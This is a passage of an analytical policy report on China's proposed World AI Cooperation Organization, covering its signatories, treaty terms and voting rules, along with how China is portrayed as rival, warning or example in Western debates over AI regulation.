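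Three weeks earlier in Rio de Janeiro, the BRICS leaders had issued their own statement on the global governance of AI. Some commentators therefore see WAICO as an offshoot of BRICS.

At first the proposal had little detail. Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese foreign ministry official, said the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business's *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. The government had not published a charter, which may be one reason Basu, writing in May 2026, found no developing country backing the body.

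Representatives of 29 states signed the organization's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Dominica signed on 30 July and that Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed the next day. By 9 November, Xinhua put the total at 38 but did not list the signatories.

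A state that signs the agreement becomes a member only after ratifying it, and the agreement needs three ratifications to take effect. China's legislature was the first to ratify it, on 6 November. Russia's government accepted it later that month in a decree that came into force on 26 November. Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, gives 26 November as the date the agreement took effect, which would mean that a third state had ratified it, but the site may have taken the date from the Russian decree. Unless a third state has ratified the agreement, WAICO does not yet exist in law. On 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry still described the organisation as in preparation.

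### Who signed and who stayed out

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the first 37 signatories and counts Russia as part of Asia.

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (16) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
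| Africa (13) | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean (5) | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe (3) | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

A Chinese science exchange centre estimates that these 37 states contain nearly half of the world's land and people. On current population figures, their share of the world's people is closer to two-fifths, and more than 40% of those people live in China.

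No G7 or EU country is on the list, and neither are Australia, New Zealand or South Korea. India, Nigeria, Egypt and Mexico are also absent. The Thai prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, praised China's contribution in a speech at the opening of the 2026 conference, but Thailand did not sign.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law who analysed the agreement article by article, thinks some states will never join because they already have mandatory AI rules, as the EU does. This is doubtful, because Vietnam and Kazakhstan both signed despite having binding AI laws. Serbia also signed, although it is a candidate for EU membership and would have to apply the AI Act as a member. None of the three had to change its domestic rules to sign. Governments that stayed out more likely objected to who leads the organisation or saw little benefit in joining.

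### What the agreement provides

The agreement opens membership to every state and sets no criteria. However, the Council, made up of all the members, has to approve each application, so members could still turn a country away for political reasons. The Council can also admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers.

The Council makes the decisions, and a Secretariat in Shanghai carries them out. At its annual meeting, the Council elects a chair "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". The agreement does not define the chair's powers, presumably leaving them to the rules of procedure.

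Members try to decide by consensus. If that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and at least two-thirds of all members must attend. With 29 members, 20 would have to attend and 14 votes could pass a decision. Magliveras puts the figure at 13, but two-thirds of 20 is slightly more than that. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend and 18 could pass a decision, which is less than half the membership. If abstentions do not count as votes, as is usual in the UN, the number could be lower.

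If only three states ratify at first, two could meet and decide for the whole organisation, and if one of them abstained, the other's vote would be enough. Magliveras warns that WAICO would then in effect become a bilateral arrangement. This risk applies mainly to its first months, and more ratifications would remove it.

WAICO bases its annual dues on the scale used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which has ten contribution classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider a country's level of development. WAICO can accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. It may also earn revenue from cooperative projects, presumably by charging for services.

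China has one vote, like every other member, and Magliveras describes no veto. China's influence is more likely to come from hosting the Secretariat and from funding, including donations by Chinese technology companies if the Council accepts them.

The organisation deals only with civilian AI. Its functions include training, joint research, open-source development, cooperation with the UN, and matching members that need AI products or skills with members that can supply them. The function most relevant to state oversight is aligning members' "AI development strategies, governance rules and technical standards". China could use it to promote TC260's standards or its filing procedure, and other members could use it to promote their own rules. But the agreement does not name a standard to align with, and the list of functions includes no inspections, model tests or penalties.

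Magliveras thinks WAICO could eventually produce binding principles without a new treaty. The work priorities SESEC describes for WAICO are more modest: training, matching supply with demand and supporting the UN. They do not include drafting guidelines, which Ma had presented in 2025 as the first task.

### Fifteen instruments on one scale

Guey and colleagues, four of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing and one at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, tried to work out, before WAICO had done anything, what kind of organisation it would be. In a draft dated June 2026 they compared it with fourteen other international AI instruments, from the Bletchley Declaration to the African Union's AI strategy. They recorded each one's membership gate, the condition a state must meet to join. A gate can be shared values, a level of capability or a region, and some instruments have no gate.

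They also scored how strongly each text emphasised certain principles, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each, and combined five of the scores into an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

Scores range from −2 to +3. The EU AI Act scores −2.0, which is possible only for a text that gives full weight to rights and safety and none to sovereignty, development or open cooperation. The calculation is (0 + 0 + 0) − (1 + 1) = −2.0. Several combinations could produce WAICO's +2.0, and Guey and colleagues report only the totals. The 2025 action plan's principles include sovereignty, development, open cooperation and safety but not rights, so a likely breakdown is (1 + 1 + 1) − (0 + 1) = +2.0.

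The table shows ten of the fifteen instruments. Breadth runs from 0 for a small club to 1 for a body open to all states. The last column is a separate score, from 0 to 2, for how much each instrument emphasises closing the gap between rich and poor countries.

| Instrument | Orientation | Breadth | Emphasis on the divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO (as proposed) | +2.0 | 1.00 | 2 |
| BRICS statement on AI | +2.0 | 0.40 | 2 |
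| China's 2023 initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 | 2 |
| African Union AI strategy | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 2 |
| UN Dialogue and scientific panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 2 |
| Bletchley summit | −1.0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Global Partnership on AI | −1.0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Council of Europe convention | −1.5 | 0.40 | 0 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 0 |

Guey and colleagues argue from these scores that WAICO fills a gap. Western-led bodies concentrate on rights and safety and admit states that share their values. UN bodies admit all states, but their work is based on human rights. No existing organisation combined open membership with an agenda of sovereignty and development. Only China's 2023 initiative came close, but it was a declaration with no staff or members.

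The formula partly determines this result. Because it subtracts safety, adding a strong safety chapter to a text moves its score one point towards the EU, even if its content on sovereignty stays the same. A regime that gives strong weight to both sovereignty and safety scores zero, the same as one that ignores both. This is a poor fit for China, where the official concept of safety, *anquan*, includes protecting the state.

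The scale also has three principles on the positive side and two on the negative, so an instrument with full marks on all five would score +1.0 and look mildly inclined towards sovereignty and development.

Whether the region counts as empty depends on small scoring judgments. UNESCO's recommendation, which is open to all states, scores +1.0. If a second reader gave it half a point more for openness or half a point less for safety, it would score +1.5, the same as China's 2023 initiative, which Guey and colleagues place inside the supposedly empty region. They acknowledge that they have not tested whether a second person would give the same scores, but they have released their data so that others can check.

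The choice of texts matters too. The AI Act is a law for EU members that outside governments cannot join, whereas WAICO is an organisation seeking members. The sample includes the Bletchley and Seoul summits but omits Paris and New Delhi, where governments from several regions gave more attention to sharing AI's benefits. Including them would probably have made the field look less divided.

Regardless of the formula, none of the eight Western-led instruments received the top score for closing the gap between rich and poor countries, while six of the other seven did. This contrast would be somewhat weaker if the omitted summits were included, but it is consistent with the UN's consultation before the Geneva Dialogue, in which governments ranked capacity-building first.

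The researchers could score WAICO only from speeches and plans, which tend to be broader than negotiated texts. They gave it 1 out of 5 for institutional machinery, the joint lowest of the fifteen. The signed agreement would raise that score to 4, the same as the Global Partnership on AI, because WAICO now has a charter, voting rules, a list of signatories and, on paper, a secretariat. It lacks only an agreed budget.

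### Three predictions

Guey and colleagues also made three predictions so that others could test their reading once the organisation took shape. They wrote weeks before the signing, but reports were already circulating about which regions the invited states came from, so the predictions were not entirely blind.

The organization's members were expected to be mostly developing countries that are largely absent from Western-led bodies. This was right, with some exceptions. Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and China itself had all signed the Bletchley Declaration.

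They also predicted that the founding agreement would set no political or values-based condition for membership. The agreement sets none, though the Council votes on applications and could apply an unwritten one.

Their last prediction was that few members would also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, which a group of mostly advanced economies launched in 2020 and defined by human rights and shared democratic values. Of the 37 countries that signed the Shanghai agreement, only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to the partnership. But most of the partnership's members are rich democracies, so a small overlap was almost certain if the earlier prediction about developing countries was right.

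India is harder for the study to explain. It belongs to the Global Partnership, but it is also a member of BRICS, whose leaders' statement on AI has the same score as WAICO, +2.0. If a preference for sovereignty and development explained who joined, India should have joined too. Rivalry with China and a wish to lead developing countries itself, as it did at the New Delhi summit, are more plausible reasons for staying out, but the index measures neither.

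All three predictions came true or nearly did, but they cannot show what the organisation will do, because a rival to Western institutions, a helper of the UN and a meeting place for developing countries could each have had the same members and been as open to others.

### Rival, complement or caucus

Chinese officials present WAICO as support for the UN. Under the agreement, the organisation follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes convergence with the UN's work on AI. At the opening of the 2026 conference, Xi Jinping called for recognition of the UN's important role and said that WAICO answered "the call of the Global South" (李, 2026). A commentary by the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) had called the proposed body "complementary, not contradictory" and described the existing forums as partial and often exclusionary.

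Guterres gave this reading some support. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he calls the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and says that every nation needs a seat at the table. This was a diplomatic welcome from a guest, reported by the host's news agency, and it did not commit the UN to working through Shanghai. According to a summary by Caixin Global, he also asked for common standards, grounded in international law, for testing models, identifying risks and assigning liability. These requests are closer to the concerns of the safety summits than anything in WAICO's work priorities.

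The UN and WAICO may also compete for the same work. Guterres said that the UN would soon propose a global fund for AI development and that more than 20 countries, including China, had joined its capacity-building network. The UN's Dialogue must operate within existing resources, while WAICO can collect dues and accept donations from companies. A government that wants training for its officials, such as Zambia's, may well turn to whichever organization can fund it.

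In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from a Bratislava think tank, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 describes the organization as part of a Chinese strategy to build parallel institutions with little regard for human rights law. He thinks it could succeed without replacing existing forums. By training officials, setting standards and building networks, it could make Chinese approaches look normal, and members could then promote them elsewhere. He regards Serbia's signature as a warning for Europe, but judges that China's leadership has so far been more aspiration than impact.

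Caster's mechanism is plausible and has a basis in the agreement, which includes the task of aligning governance rules, but there is no example of it yet. Vietnam signed five months after its AI law took effect, and that law draws heavily on the EU's. Members can also belong to several institutions at once, and Brazil and Kenya show no sign of leaving the others. The United States and China have also kept talking, and The Business Times' *Waico* notes that they announced a dialogue on AI on 26 September, ten weeks after the signing.

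Veronika Blablová of CEIAS thinks WAICO may be better understood as a container for China's existing projects with individual countries than mainly as a body for setting norms. The pledges Xi made the day after the signing support her view. China promised 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars for developing countries over five years, AI application centres with six regional groups including the African Union and BRICS, and access for 30 countries to Mazu, its AI weather-warning system. China could have done all of this without a new organisation. Even if every training place went to the 37 other signatories, each would get an average of about 27 a year.

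In her view, China would gain more partners, a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN and new openings for Chinese AI products. Norms would then spread more through models and data centres than through documents, much as refusals trained into Chinese models have reached users abroad who download them. She also thinks the organisation could improve safety. Researchers have found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into harmful answers than comparable Western ones, and an organisation that pressed for better testing could help the countries that use them.

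In the same collection, the economist Alicia García Herrero points out that Chinese laboratories earn little from models that anyone can download for free, and that fierce competition keeps reducing their profit margins. Members that come to rely on cheap Chinese models may therefore find that the companies can no longer afford to produce them.

Guey and colleagues also prefer to see the organization as a caucus, where developing countries agree on a position in Shanghai and carry it into larger forums. Chinese officials have encouraged this idea. In October, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that global governance could not become fairer unless the Global South's collective capacity grew, and that developing countries needed more representation and a stronger voice, according to Xinhua's *Çin, yapay zeka işbirliği örgütüne daha fazla ülke katılımını olumlu karşılayacak*.

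Developing countries already have a caucus in the Group of 77 and China, which is much larger than WAICO and includes India, Nigeria and Egypt. China's Group of Friends on AI capacity-building gives them another. WAICO has 38 signatories, about a fifth of the UN's members. It could give these countries a permanent staff working only on AI, which the other groups lack, but that staff would sit in Shanghai, and China would be by far the most capable member in AI. When WAICO's members agree on a position, it will be hard to tell whether China persuaded the others or the reverse. An issue on which their interests diverge, such as whether importing countries may inspect the Chinese models they buy, would be a better test of China's influence.

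## How China is portrayed in Western arguments about AI risk

Western politicians, companies and campaigners often cite China when arguing about how their own governments should handle AI. Some present it as a rival that will pull ahead if democracies regulate. Others use it as a warning of what a state can do to its citizens with AI, or as an example of a government that has already regulated AI.

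| China as | Claim | Usual policy conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | China will take the lead if Western governments slow their companies down | Fewer rules at home, or tighter limits on selling chips to China |
| Warning | The Chinese state uses AI to score, watch and censor its citizens | Ban such uses at home and promote Western technology abroad |
| Example | China already enforces AI rules and wants to cooperate | Regulate at home and negotiate with Beijing |

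### The rival

Years before ChatGPT, American technology companies were arguing that regulation would make them fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the US Senate that restricting work on facial recognition would have this effect, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* finds the same argument in campaigns against a federal data protection law, antitrust reforms and an AI accountability bill. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that California's AI safety bill, which the governor later vetoed, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and cited competition with China in support of every proposal, including looser copyright limits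 on training data.

The Trump administration's AI plan, published in July 2025, was titled "Winning the Race". Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026) reports that the administration called victory "imperative" in the plan and said companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape". Members of both parties talk this way. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a May 2025 Senate hearing at which the Republican Ted Cruz said America "has to beat China" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". By January 2026 the Republican congressman Blake Moore worried that such language had become commonplace and asked what strategies lay behind it.

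Politicians have used the AI race with China to justify conflicting policies. Republicans have cited it in favour of coal power and faster permits. Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat, cited it in opposing the administration's decision to let some AI chips go to China, while the chipmaker Nvidia and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued that America wins by getting the world to run on its technology. Since 2026 the race has also been used to justify more government control. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) notes that tying AI to national security encourages the government to review and license American models, and CERRE finds that federal policy has moved closer to Chinese policy in the name of beating China. Because people cite the race for both selling and withholding chips, and for both deregulation and licensing, citing it is not enough to show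 whether a particular safety rule is wise.

People worried about catastrophic risk have also based arguments on the AI race with China. In 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that allied countries build powerful AI quickly while denying their rivals the chips to do the same. The Internet Governance Project calls it incoherent to seek global limits on AI while cutting off China, whose agreement those limits would need. That criticism goes too far, since the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated arms limits while restricting trade in technology. But chip controls give Beijing a reason to suspect that American talk of safety is a way to hold China back.

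Bradford's three models have also entered the argument. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 and found that speakers often treated light regulation as part of being American. At the hearing on election deepfakes, Rijul Gupta, who runs an AI company, cited Bradford's book and cautioned senators against "adopting the Chinese model approach". He agreed that something had to be done, but in the passage Leach quotes he does not mention any specific Chinese rule, including the labelling rules for synthetic media, which were the most relevant to the hearing. Leach grouped statements by theme and did not count them, so the analysis illustrates how witnesses used the argument but not how often.

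CSET searched more than seven million news articles from 2012 to 2020 for four ways of framing AI: great-power competition, killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work. By 2020 competition appeared about as often as the other three combined. But more than 95% of the articles, many of them plain financial reporting, used none of the four, so competition was the leading frame in only a small part of the coverage, at least before ChatGPT. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) coded 100 more recent articles and found 249 instances of industry shaping regulation to suit its interests. "National interest" was the third most common justification, after claims that regulation stifles innovation and creates red tape. Appeals to national interest do not always mention China, and a sample of 100 articles chosen to study industry influence cannot show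 how common such appeals are elsewhere.

Whether China is in an AI race depends on the goal of the race. There is little evidence that the Chinese state is trying to reach superintelligence first. According to Transformer, China's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for spreading AI through the economy, does not mention artificial general intelligence, and the government has not pooled the country's computing power, as such an effort would require. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build artificial general intelligence, but they have far less money than their American competitors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the scholar Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The Transformer article draws on a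 paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so the two sources are not independent.

Chinese officials also described a race, but one for national leadership in AI. Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach compared 81 official American, Chinese and EU documents from 2016 to mid-2023 in *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)*. In the Chinese documents, the government aims to make China a global AI superpower by 2030, first catching up with the United States and then passing it. These documents give more weight to the economy and society than to military uses, though governments are least likely to publish their military plans.

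*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to join a race it is not yet running. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai complained that the American plan's opening line about "global dominance" made it harder to argue for safety guardrails in China.

The slogan "if we regulate, China wins" also implies that China does not regulate, but Chinese companies must satisfy officials before they open a chatbot to the public. Moonshot works under those rules. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in August 2026 on the Vals Index, a comparison of leading models, behind two Anthropic models. Checks before launch therefore do not rule out strong models, though they may slow companies down and could have delayed Kimi K3.

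A narrower version of the argument holds up better. The Chinese checks exempt models that stay inside a laboratory, so they place few limits on research. An opponent of California's bill could fairly say that its safety protocols and outside audits would have put a burden on American developers that Chinese developers did not face. How much that matters depends on the cost of the protocols and audits compared with the cost of training the models, a comparison the slogan leaves out.

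### The warning

American speakers often present China as both a rival and a warning. Stephan Lang, a former US ambassador for information policy, told Roll Call that China uses data to monitor its citizens and networks to suppress dissent, and that America should therefore promote its own technology abroad. In Europe, the same fear is more commonly associated with the "social credit score". In the popular image, the Chinese government gives every citizen a single number that rises with good behaviour, falls with bad, and decides who may travel or borrow money.

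Legal scholars who work from Chinese documents have rejected that picture for years. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School has argued repeatedly that no such national score exists. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University described social credit in 2018 as a collection of separate initiatives with a similar logic, which central planners had tried to bring together under a 2014 outline. The popular image merges several of them:

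- Courts publish a blacklist of people who could pay a judgment but refuse to, and bar them from flights and high-speed trains.
- Regulators keep records of whether companies and individuals obey the law, and much of this work concerns companies.
- Some cities have tried points schemes. In Rongcheng, in Shandong province, residents started with 1,000 points.
- Sesame Credit, a private score from an affiliate of Alibaba, gives its users perks such as waived deposits.

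China's social credit schemes can do harm. A person listed by a court in error may be unable to travel to work, and publicly naming debtors can punish their families too. In December 2020 the central government told local authorities to stop inventing penalties without a legal basis, which suggests that some had. But most of the system consists of lists and databases, and needs little or no AI.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned social scoring since February 2025. The ban covers AI systems that rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the rating leads to bad treatment that is out of proportion to the behaviour or takes place in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. China's court blacklist does punish people in an unrelated setting, since it stops people with unpaid debts from buying plane tickets. But a list that clerks compile from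 judgments is not an AI system, so the ban would probably not apply to this best-known part of social credit even if China were in the EU.

Some of the history of the EU's ban on social scoring suggests that the image of China as a state that grades its citizens shaped it. The European Commission's first draft, in April 2021, banned scoring only by public authorities or on their behalf, which matches that image. Journalists explaining the ban often pointed to China.

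Europe also had its own reasons to ban social scoring. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined data from many agencies to flag people as likely to commit welfare or tax fraud. The image of an all-seeing state does not explain why legislators later extended the AI Act's ban to private companies. The act does not name China, and the Commission's 2025 guidance on the ban uses examples that resemble European cases, such as a welfare agency that predicts fraud from the nationality of a claimant's spouse. The idea that data from one part of life should not count against someone in another also has a long history in European data protection law.

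This image of China probably made the EU's ban on social scoring easier to explain and harder to oppose, but the public record does not show that the EU would have allowed scoring without it. Showing that would take the Commission's internal papers or interviews with its drafters. The idea has since spread to Kazakhstan, which is friendly with Beijing and bans social scoring in its own AI law.

Social credit is also weak evidence of how China regulates AI, since it is a way of using records about people and companies. Chatbot filing gives the warning a stronger basis, because officials require companies to build political limits into the product.

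### The example

By contrast, *Nature*'s editorial *China is leading the world on AI governance* (2025) compared China's proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) with the situation in the United States, which had no national AI regulation and left companies largely to police themselves. The editorial argued that such a body was in every country's interest and urged governments to "get on board".

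The editorial was right that China had binding national rules while the United States had few. But it recommended joining WAICO before anyone could read the founding agreement, which turned out to provide for no inspections or model tests. It also mentioned the possibility that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, a danger China's binding rules did not address.

Some safety campaigners use China to answer the rivalry argument. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, collects Chinese statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) as evidence that Beijing would coordinate. One is Xi Jinping's call in July 2026 to "forestall loss of control". Speeches like this weaken the claim that China would never negotiate, but they require little commitment, and a government can want an agreement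 while disliking inspections.

Chinese rules are better evidence that regulation is feasible, because they show that a government can impose checks before launch and still have a large AI industry. The filing system does not show whether officials could reliably check a model for dangerous abilities, which is a harder question.

Analysts who know the rules well tend to recommend them selectively. Brookings' *The US and its allies should engage with China on AI law*, written when the CAC had cleared only five companies, argues for engagement but calls China's ideological control "simply unacceptable in liberal democracies". Graham Webster of Stanford University gives a similar judgment in an interview in *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan* (Hendrix, 2025). He says the Chinese rules are coherent and already working, and that they cover both legitimate public safety and political censorship.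 His example of a clear rule is the ban on using customers' personal data to charge some of them more.

In ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026), a discussion among specialists, one contributor suggested that China can show other governments which policy tools work, even if their goals differ. Another pointed to a recent case in Hangzhou. A company told a worker who checked the quality of a language model that AI could now do much of his job, offered him a lower-paid post and dismissed him when he refused. The court ruled the dismissal illegal and ordered compensation. An arbitration commission in Beijing ruled similarly, reasoning that adopting AI is a business decision and not an outside shock.

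Neither ruling is an example of state oversight, because the worker had to bring a claim and a tribunal then applied labour law. A Western government could borrow the principle without copying any part of the filing system. Legislators elsewhere can likewise use the draft AI laws by Chinese academics that a third contributor described, whether or not China adopts them. One draft would make a company that retaliates against a whistleblower pay at least twelve months' wages.

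### Threat and mission

A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that Western and Chinese policymakers tell different stories about what AI is for. The White House's 2022 AI Bill of Rights and the EU's AI Act treat AI as a threat to people's rights, while China's 2017 development plan presents it as a national mission, part of the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation". In the writer's view, the threat story gives Western governments a mandate mainly to constrain AI. These governments split authority among several cautious regulators and leave hospitals and schools unsure what they may use. The mission story, the writer argues, helps Beijing to centralise, as it did when it created the National Data Administration in 2023, and gives institutions a clearer signal.

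*The Many Morals of AI* (2026) used language models to judge whether each of 8,924 AI articles from English-language newspapers and broadcasters in several regions drew a cautionary moral. The odds of a cautionary moral were about 54% lower in the two China-based papers than in the North American ones. After adjusting for how positive or negative the articles were overall, the gap shrank to about 35%. But the two papers are the state-owned China Daily and Hong Kong's South China Morning Post. Both write in English, largely for foreigners and international business, so they are a poor guide to what people in China read.

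The policy comparison is weaker because it sets a Western rights charter beside a Chinese industrial strategy. Comparing documents of the same kind reverses much of the contrast. The American AI Action Plan is a call to national effort, while China's Interim Measures for chatbots list many risks and prohibitions. Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues also find a split within the West, with American officials writing mainly about staying ahead and the EU giving far more space to rights and trust.

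The writer also cites conversations with 25 Australian, Chinese and American professionals, in which clinicians and teachers described using AI tools without knowing whether their employers allowed it. This is good evidence that unclear rules are a problem, but it does not show that a sense of threat made the rules unclear, since federal governments often divide authority over health and education for reasons unrelated to AI.

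China's emphasis on use over invention also has practical causes. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Transformer that it suits a country with fewer advanced chips, a strong industrial base and plenty of data from individual industries. *From innovation to deployment* (Wu, 2025), an article on China's 2025 global action plan, presents the approach as a way for poorer countries to obtain affordable, working systems. But Wu, who works at Fudan University in Shanghai, concedes that the plan's promises of inclusion are state-centric and "lack operational substance".

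### Everyone else

In *Beyond the AI arms race*, a July 2026 essay for Cambridge's Bennett School, Aleksei Turobov argues that describing AI as a race between the United States and China leaves out most governments. Turobov, the lead author of the Cambridge study of four international bodies, draws here on 1,041 policy documents from a wider set of organisations, including the UN, the OECD and NATO. He accepts that the competition is real, but argues that Western policymakers who look only at who is ahead miss the rules that other countries are developing together.

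Turobov thinks influence also comes from hosting discussions. ASEAN has made separate arrangements on AI with the US, China and India without adopting anyone's model. The OECD's AI principles were non-binding in 2019 but had become the G20's baseline by 2024. If he is right, a Western government that asks only whether Malaysia is on America's side or China's will mistake a deliberate strategy for indecision.

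He is less convincing when he extends the Cambridge study's claim of functional equivalence to transparency. Under ASEAN's approach, a rejected loan applicant would at least learn that AI was involved, but the applicant might not under APEC's, in which officials consider a system before it is used.

Treating the United States and China as the only two players in AI is fairly accurate for development, since American and Chinese companies build almost all the leading models. It is more misleading for regulation, because other countries also write and influence the rules. Vietnam's AI law draws on European and Korean texts, and South Korea set its own threshold for powerful AI.

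### The reply that the threat is real

He and Heeks, in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, reviewed 62 publications that use the term "AI cold war". They set out the case for taking the narrative seriously, which is that most advances in AI have both civilian and military uses, software is harder to contain than missiles, and both governments are investing in military AI. China's armed forces have been moving towards "intelligentized warfare". The main criticisms He and Heeks found in the same literature are that the narrative exaggerates Chinese capabilities, serves technology companies and defence contractors, and makes cooperation harder. The first criticism has weakened most, because some of the figures behind it date from 2020 and Chinese models are now much closer to the best American ones.

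Chhabra (2025), a former White House technology adviser, argued in Senate testimony in December 2025 that Beijing wants to control critical technologies and make the rest of the world depend on it. The Strategist's 2026 article on WAICO, *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive*, warns that democracies must not let China repeat with AI its export success with 5G equipment and drones. Chinese companies also talk about rivalry. According to ChinaFile, Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security firm 360, said that winners and losers in cybersecurity will depend on who first uses AI agents for attack and defence.

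The evidence of repression in China does not depend on Western framing. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app used in Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghurs, and described how the system behind it gathered data on residents and flagged some for investigation over lawful behaviour such as using too much electricity. Police sent some of those people to detention camps. This abuse is far better documented than the single citizen score, and it more closely resembles another practice banned by the AI Act, predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime.

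Most critics of the race story accept these facts. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that "the competition itself is real" but that politicians use it to "unlock" other policies that need to stand on their own merits. A senator could accept all of Chhabra's testimony and still vote for safety audits, on the grounds that a stolen or uncontrolled American model would also help China. The same senator could accept Human Rights Watch's findings and still want companies to label AI-generated video, as China and South Korea require.

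## Whether Western framings crowd out other models

If Western framings crowd out countries that regulate AI through officials, those countries should be missing from the bodies that discuss AI risk, the sources experts cite, the criteria on scorecards, and the risks that leading reports discuss at length. This should be true even where their rules are relevant and outsiders can read them. Leaving China's labelling rules out of a hearing on deepfakes is therefore better evidence of crowding out than leaving its chatbot registry out of a paper on biological weapons, since the registry's filing tests do not cover weapons.

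Poor countries have little say in many international negotiations, whatever their domestic rules, so their absence from debates about AI risk is weak evidence on its own that Western framings crowd out other models. It is more useful to compare countries of similar wealth and power that regulate differently. If Western framings are the cause, a country that relies on government checks should have less influence than an equally powerful one that relies on individual rights or company promises.

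### Membership

In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) argue that Western forums sideline the priorities of the "Global Majority," a group of countries that largely overlaps with the Global South. They argue that a country must help start a text to be included, and that attending from the margins or signing a finished text is not enough.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject, is a strong example for critics who say Western framings crowd out other models. As Schwab and colleagues report, eleven states from outside the Council took part in the negotiations. Five were Latin American (Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay), and most of the others were rich members of the OECD. No state from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or continental East Asia took part. Cameroon and Ghana joined the drafting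 committee as observers only in 2025, after the Council had adopted the text and opened it for signature.

China's absence from that list is easy to explain without Western framings crowding out other models, since the treaty's subject is human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Ghana, however, is a democracy and had no system of official checks on AI, so its domestic regulation cannot explain why it arrived late. The treaty therefore fits a complaint about neglected regions better than one about a neglected way of regulating.

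By July 2025, 16 countries had signed the convention, but none of the five Latin American countries that helped negotiate it had done so. Countries that had no part in writing the convention can also join it. Okolo and Raji point out that eight non-European countries signed the Council of Europe's older convention on personal data.

The UN's 2024 count, in which 118 countries belonged to none of seven AI initiatives, has a similar weakness as evidence about regulation. The seven were the OECD and G20 principles, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 ministers' statement, the Bletchley and Seoul texts, and the group that drafted the Council of Europe convention. China took part in two, the G20 principles and Bletchley. Vietnam took part in none, but it had no AI law in 2024, so it cannot have been left out because of one.

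Repeating the count today would give almost the same answer, because most of the seven are finished texts or closed groups. Many more governments now take part in newer forums, though mostly in ones that cannot bind anyone. The New Delhi Declaration has 91 endorsements, and 163 countries sent delegations to the UN's Dialogue in Geneva. About 28 of the 37 states that signed the agreement for China's new organisation in July 2026 had belonged to none of the seven.

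### Sources

Early surveys of AI ethics left out much of the world. In 2019 Anna Jobin and two colleagues in Zurich collected 84 sets of guidelines. The United States and Britain had produced more than a third of them, and no African or South American country had produced one of its own. But the survey covered only documents in English and four other European languages, so it could not have included texts available only in Chinese or Arabic.

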